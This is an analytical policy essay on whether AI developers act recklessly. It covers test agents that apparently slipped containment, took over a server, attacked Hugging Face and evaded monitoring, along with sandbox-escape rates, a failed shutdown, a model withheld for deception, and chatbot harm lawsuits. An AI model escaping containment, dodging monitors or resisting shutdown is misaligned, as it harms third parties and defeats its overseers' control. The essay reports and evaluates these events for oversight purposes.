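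It is difficult to say what OpenAI knew, because different people there knew different things. One team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. The responders on 27 June knew that agents in a cybersecurity test were using the board and had used the server to reach other parts of the network. Those who rebuilt the server in July knew that agents had taken control of it. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the board or grasp what it meant. The company has conceded that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

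American courts disagree about whether to combine what a company's employees each knew. In 1987 a federal appeals court allowed a jury to do so in a case against the Bank of New England, but other courts have been reluctant. Under the Code, liability generally depends on what the board or senior managers authorised or recklessly tolerated. The published evidence does not yet meet that stricter test, because it does not show that anyone senior understood the danger and went ahead.

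OpenAI also knew from its earlier trial of a model built for long tasks that persistent models look for gaps. It had a suitable safeguard from that trial, a monitor that follows a whole task, but it did not run its monitors on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI has since calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors knowing what they had missed.

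OpenAI had a good reason to run the tests, because a developer needs to know what its model can do to choose the right safeguards. In early experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. Removing those protections for a test may be justified, but the test then needs much stronger containment and monitoring than a product does. OpenAI monitored these tests less than it monitored most of its staff's everyday coding. The purpose of the tests did not require the reduced monitoring, or require OpenAI to restart them on 7 July before it understood what had happened.

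OpenAI conceded most of the argument about due care when it wrote that "this incident should never have occurred". It can fairly answer that the agents used previously unknown flaws and that its engineers had closed the ones they had found. An engineer who honestly but wrongly believes that a repair has worked is at worst negligent.

OpenAI was careless and may have been reckless. The most damaging decisions were to let the run continue on 27 June and to resume testing ten days later. To judge them, outsiders would need to know who made them, what those people had seen and what they thought might happen. The investigators' remit excluded this, though California's lawsuit over the break-in may reveal some of it. By the time of the September escape, OpenAI knew the danger well, but it had written down its assumptions, was monitoring the run and caught the agent quickly. Although the failed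 shutdown was a serious lapse, OpenAI took much more care than it had in July.

### Harm to people who use chatbots

The lawsuits over chatbots concern products that the companies had released to the public, not systems that escaped from a test. The people who suffered were mostly users, some of them children.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026; Florida had sued the company in June. According to Tech Policy Press, the eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. It announced further protections for teenagers on 30 October.

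More than a dozen private suits make similar claims. The best known comes from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI squeezed its safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to launch before a Google product. They also say its systems flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he broke its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

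Courts have decided very little. Megan Garcia sued the companion service Character.AI, along with Google, in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected by the First Amendment, which removed an early obstacle for other families. Both companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence. Character.AI, which had stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s, announced its bankruptcy in October. The states' suits against OpenAI are recent, and there seems to be no final judgment yet on whether ChatGPT caused a user's death.

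If the Raines can prove their claims about the flagged messages, they will have better evidence of knowledge than anyone has published about the Hugging Face attack, because the warnings concerned one identifiable person. Causation will be harder to prove, because many people who talk to a chatbot about suicide were already in danger, and some may have found the chatbot helpful.

These cases also test the industry's argument that companies learn by releasing models gradually. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered and agreed with users too readily, which is the kind of quick correction the company promises. The families complain that it learned other lessons much more slowly, and only after people had died.

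### Why incident counts don't measure risk

It would help to know if AI is becoming more dangerous each time somebody uses it, but public counts of incidents cannot show this. The *AI Index* takes its incident counts from the AI Incident Database, whose editors rely largely on news reports. Any such count is the product of three numbers:

reported incidents = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents reported

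Only the total number of reported incidents is public, and it rose by 55 percent between 2024 and 2025. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 and journalists reported the same share of incidents, the risk per use fell by about 22 percent. If use grew by only a quarter and the share reported stayed the same, the risk rose by about 24 percent. If use doubled and journalists reported twice the share of incidents, the risk fell by 61 percent. ChatGPT's weekly users doubled from 400 million to 800 million between February and October 2025, but nobody outside the companies knows how much use of all AI systems grew, or how much of it was risky.

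Growth on this scale can make a problem look worse even when its rate stays the same. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that was 1.2 million people a week. The same rate would give 1.8 million among the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI reported in September 2026. The figure measures users in distress, not users harmed by ChatGPT, but any count of harm would grow in the same way.

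The databases also give very different events equal weight. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved 700 agents, might count as one entry, the same as a single fake video. Late disclosure distorts the trend as well. A count made in August would have missed the June incident in Australia, because OpenAI did not tell the authorities until September.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. OpenAI now publishes reports on its models' misbehaviour, including cases that outsiders would probably never have discovered. A competitor that publishes nothing will have fewer recorded incidents, even if its agents behave worse.

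## What evidence would settle the dispute

Counting incidents cannot show whether developers are reckless, but other evidence might. A useful test is one on which critics and defenders would bet differently. Another month without a catastrophe doesn't qualify, because most critics expect that too. These four tests come closer:

| Test | Supports "reckless" | Supports "controlled" | Public so far | Who holds the rest |
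|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Costly restraint** | Developers hold back only when ordered to or when waiting is cheap | They repeatedly give up revenue or a lead over a danger that outsiders can confirm | Announcements, release dates, share prices | Developers: training schedules, computing records, refused requests for delay |
| **Expensive compliance** | Auditors find that a company bent its rules when a launch depended on them | Auditors find that it followed them and paid the price | Safety frameworks, their revisions, a few outside reviews | Developers, and the auditors they are now hiring |
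| **Incident rates and disclosure** | Serious incidents per use stay level or rise, and outsiders keep learning of them late | The rate and the delay both fall | Individual incident reports, some rates from tests | Developers: usage figures and incident logs |
| **Accuracy of risk estimates** | Estimates are usually too low | Errors are small and run in both directions | Risk reports, mostly in words | Developers and embedded evaluators |

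### Has anyone held back at real cost?

Restraint is evidence that a company is careful only if it requires some sacrifice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful company would delay a worrying model 60 percent of the time and a careless one 20 percent. Someone who starts at even odds should, after seeing one delay, think it 75 percent likely that the company is careful. If delaying requires so little sacrifice that the careless company would also do it half the time, that probability is only about 55 percent.

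The best-known cases from 2025 and 2026 fall into three groups:

| Type | Developer and date | What it delayed or withheld | Support for the stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | OpenAI, July 2025 | A model with downloadable weights, for about three weeks | OpenAI later published its tests |
| **Safety** | Anthropic, April 2026 | General release of Mythos Preview | Partners found thousands of real software flaws with it |
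| **Safety** | OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | Hugging Face confirmed the break-in; company's word on the new model's abilities |
| **Safety** | OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | Company's word |
| **Safety** | OpenAI, September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Company's word |
| **Safety** | Anthropic, November 2026 | Main training of its next model, for at least six weeks | Company's word |
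| **Government** | Anthropic, June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, taken offline under an export-control order | The order, though officials gave no details of the danger |
| **Government** | Probably OpenAI, June 2026 | Wide release of new models, at officials' request | Company's word |
| **Commercial** | Meta, May 2025 | Its largest Llama 4 model, which had improved too little | Press reports citing insiders |

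GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer withholding a nearly finished product. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said on 28 September that it "didn't quite meet the bar". It did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which covered staying within its authority and reporting what it had done. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that OpenAI had expected to add it to its products in October. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, names GPT-6 Astra as the new model's predecessor, so version 6.1 apparently never came out.

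OpenAI therefore lost several weeks of sales of an improved model. The timing is somewhat suspicious, because OpenAI announced the decision a day before its developer conference and a White House meeting on AI safety. But companies don't usually like to admit that a new product behaves worse than the old one, which makes the stated reason more believable.

Anthropic's training delay is harder to judge. Amodei disclosed on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining, the first phase of training, from November to January. He wanted to improve alignment and the protection of the model's weights first, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others. The company may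 extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

All this looks expensive, yet Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, a gain of roughly $100 billion on its $1.5 trillion listing valuation. One morning's trading proves little, especially after a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. But if investors do reward restraint, the delay better supports Amodei's belief that the market rewards care, and it is weaker evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices.

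The six-week delay may also do little for safety. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this slightly understates the effect. The same delay can matter a great deal to a company whose rivals are a few months behind.

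Outsiders can't yet confirm the reason for Anthropic's declared six-week pause in pretraining. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would expose such a trick.

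An audit would be more dependable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power among customers, capabilities research and other work, and that an independent auditor check the figures. If capabilities research at Anthropic used as much computing power in December as in October, the company probably just rearranged its work, much as OpenAI's researchers did when OpenAI restricted Astra in August.

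Those figures would not reveal motives, which may be mixed. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears*, reports that in September Altman was discussing a joint safety pause with his staff while OpenAI was so short of computing capacity that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argues that the wish to slow down may be sincere but would also be strategically useful to the leading companies. A mixed motive need not disqualify a case. Whether the company would have gone ahead without the safety problem matters more, and internal records could often show this.

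A list of delays has a bigger gap, because it leaves out the times a company should have waited and didn't. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. Three delays would be an impressive record if safety staff had asked for four, but a poor one if they had asked for forty. Only the companies know how many such requests their managers refused.

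### Following the rules when it is expensive

An ordinary audit could easily miss the decisions that matter. Suppose a developer makes 100 decisions a year under its safety framework, and following the rules is inconvenient in only five of them. If the developer broke the rules in all five and followed them in the other 95, an auditor would still report 95 percent compliance.

Auditors should therefore begin with decisions that had a lot of money at stake, such as what a company did when a model failed a test shortly before launch. They should also use the version of the framework in force when testing began. Otherwise, a company could pass by rewriting the rule. Anthropic narrowed a security standard in the month it first had to meet it.

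There seems to be no published audit of this kind. OpenAI's August pause is the closest example of a company complying with its framework when doing so was expensive, since the framework reportedly required the pause. But no independent auditor has published a finding that OpenAI did everything the framework required. METR has mostly examined how risky Anthropic's models are rather than whether the company kept its promises.

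Vague promises make the auditor's job harder. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine a company for violating its own framework, but it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. It is much easier for an auditor to establish whether a company waited for a particular test result than whether its executives gave enough thought to pausing. Under their White House pledge, companies are due to hire auditors by 31 December. Those auditors could supply the first good evidence in 2027 if the companies let them publish it.

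### Incidents per use, and how soon the public hears

Companies know of far more misbehaviour than they have made public. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that in September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, including escapes from sandboxes and attempts to avoid monitoring. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies, and some came from tests meant to provoke bad behaviour.

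Like the public incident counts, this total means little without the number of runs. In experiments where Claude Opus 5.5 could finish the task only by escaping its sandbox, it tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs. At that rate, 200,000 such runs would produce 3,000 escape attempts.

A fair measure would count serious incidents per task that agents attempted, using a fixed definition of "serious" and separating provoked incidents from those that arose in ordinary work. People inside the industry already disagree about what it would show. Some at OpenAI told Mills that the Hugging Face attack was a one-off and that later incidents would probably be less severe. Other executives and researchers doubted that anyone could anticipate every route a resourceful model might find. If agents do far more work in 2027 and the worst incident is much milder than the one in July 2026, that will support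 the optimists at OpenAI.

Delays in disclosure are easier to measure, but the result depends on which event they are measured from. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in one day after discovering it, but up to 11 days after its agents started breaking in and about eight weeks after an OpenAI team first noticed their message board. It did not disclose until 25 September that it was reviewing the summer's incidents on US government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. A company that looks less hard for problems can still have an excellent record of quickly disclosing the ones it finds. Regulators would need to know when each incident happened and when somebody first noticed it.

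### Whether risk estimates prove accurate

Developers now publish assessments of how dangerous their models are, but they mostly use words such as "low", which are almost impossible to prove wrong. Waiting for a catastrophe is not an acceptable way to check an estimate of its probability, but a company could forecast smaller events, such as whether outsiders will find a universal jailbreak within 90 days or whether monitors will miss a simulated attack.

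If a developer gives each of 20 such events a 10 percent chance, about two should happen. If six happen, the estimates were probably too low, because six or more would happen only about 1 percent of the time if the estimates were accurate and the events were independent. A year or two of forecasts could therefore reveal serious overconfidence without a disaster having to occur.

Critics would expect most errors to be underestimates, because the people assessing the risk work for a company that wants to sell the model. The few known cases fit that expectation. OpenAI underestimated the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. In its safety case for the September training run, it also wrongly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. But these estimates became public because something went wrong, so they don't show how often developers are right. Embedded evaluators could collect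 a more representative sample if companies gave them every forecast in advance.

A company whose jailbreak forecasts were badly wrong would deserve little trust when estimating the chance that AI takes over, though accurate jailbreak forecasts would not guarantee a good estimate of that chance.

### Why a clean record proves little

Developers have released dozens of frontier models, and none has caused a catastrophe. To see how reassuring that is, suppose that every release has the same probability *p* of causing one and that releases are independent. The chance of *n* clean releases in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the risk is the value of *p* at which such a record would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

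(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After n releases without a catastrophe, the 95 percent upper bound on the risk per release is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is about 10 percent after 30 such releases and 1 percent after about 300. If the industry released a new frontier model every two weeks, reaching 300 would take more than 11 years, and a risk of 1 percent per release would still mean a 23 percent chance of catastrophe every year.

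The bound is an upper limit, and the risk itself could be zero. Other evidence, such as tests showing that a model can't do much harm, can justify a far lower figure. But the record alone does little to settle the dispute. Thirty clean releases would have a 97 percent chance if the risk per release were 0.1 percent and a 55 percent chance if it were 2 percent, so such a record favours the lower figure by less than two to one.

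Rising capability weakens the inference further, because the next model differs from the previous 30. Suppose the risk grows by 10 percent with each release. After 30 clean releases, the upper bound for the next one is about 27 percent instead of 10. The bound never falls below about 26 percent, however long the clean record, because the early releases were so much safer that they provide almost no evidence about the latest one. Better safeguards could offset that growth, but showing that they had would require separate evidence.

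Releases aren't independent tests of safety. Thirty updates to one model, with the same training methods and safeguards, may be little more informative than a single release. The risk of human extinction is even harder to assess from past releases, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. Anyone who checks the record will find that none has occurred, whether the risk was high or low.

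Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed.

### How aviation and nuclear power study rare disasters

Aviation regulators face a more extreme form of the same difficulty. Failures that would destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean about one in a billion per hour of flight. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without such a failure to show that it meets this standard.

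Aircraft manufacturers instead work out which failures would have to combine to cause a crash, and test the parts. If a crash requires three independent systems to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, that combination will occur about once in a billion hours. This works only if the assumptions are sound. On the 737 MAX, Boeing let software push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor, and wrongly assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and respond correctly.

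Both industries also learn from near misses. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers, who receive some protection from penalties in return. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculates how close serious events at reactors came to damaging the core. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to contain the pressure. Nobody had been hurt, but the commission ranked the event among the most serious since Three Mile Island in 1979. Investigators could assess the Hugging Face attack in the same way, by asking which barriers were left and how likely they were to hold.

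Nuclear power also has a long enough history to test estimates of its accident risk. A US government study in 1975 put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed five reactors, or one for every 4,000 years of operation. The comparison is rough because the study covered only two American designs, but it is a good reason not to rely on calculations alone.

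AI developers cannot simply copy these methods. Suppose three safeguards each let through 1 dangerous attempt in 100. If they fail independently, one attempt in a million gets past all three. But if a model that beats one safeguard has an even chance of beating each of the others, one attempt in 400 gets through. Unlike a worn valve, an AI agent can look for ways around a backup system, and OpenAI's agents did look for gaps in their containment. Aircraft designs also stay in service for decades, while a frontier model may be out of date within months. OpenAI has reason to describe safety cases of aviation's rigor as a distant goal, but it could adopt confidential reporting and the systematic study of near misses much sooner.

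### What data cannot settle

Two people can agree on the size of a risk and still disagree about whether to take it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, treats a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death as roughly the most that an industrial activity should impose on a member of the public, and tolerates ten times as much for workers. Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone comes to about 1 percent a year, or 100 times the limit for the public. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 a year would consider AI well within that limit. Better evidence could in principle narrow the gap between these estimates.

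The limit is a value judgement, and the executive set it for accidents that leave most people alive. A 1 in 10,000 annual chance of killing all of the world's roughly 8 billion people amounts to an average of 800,000 deaths a year, before counting the loss of every future generation. Many people would find that risk unacceptable, but others who agree with them on the facts might accept a higher one, especially if they have a fatal disease that advanced AI might cure.

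Someone still has to choose a limit on risk, and at present company executives mostly do. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but he gives no number. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without a stated limit still sets one implicitly when it decides which safeguards are enough. Outsiders then find it harder to challenge the limit or notice if the company relaxes it.

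Whether a company may choose that limit for everyone else is a question about political authority. Lifland expects contested judgements and many serious problems when governments decide whether to block models, but still prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the risks in the public interest. Amodei's proposed law would also let the government block models. But an American agency would answer to American voters, and a catastrophe could kill people in every country. Measuring the risk cannot determine how much say those people should have.
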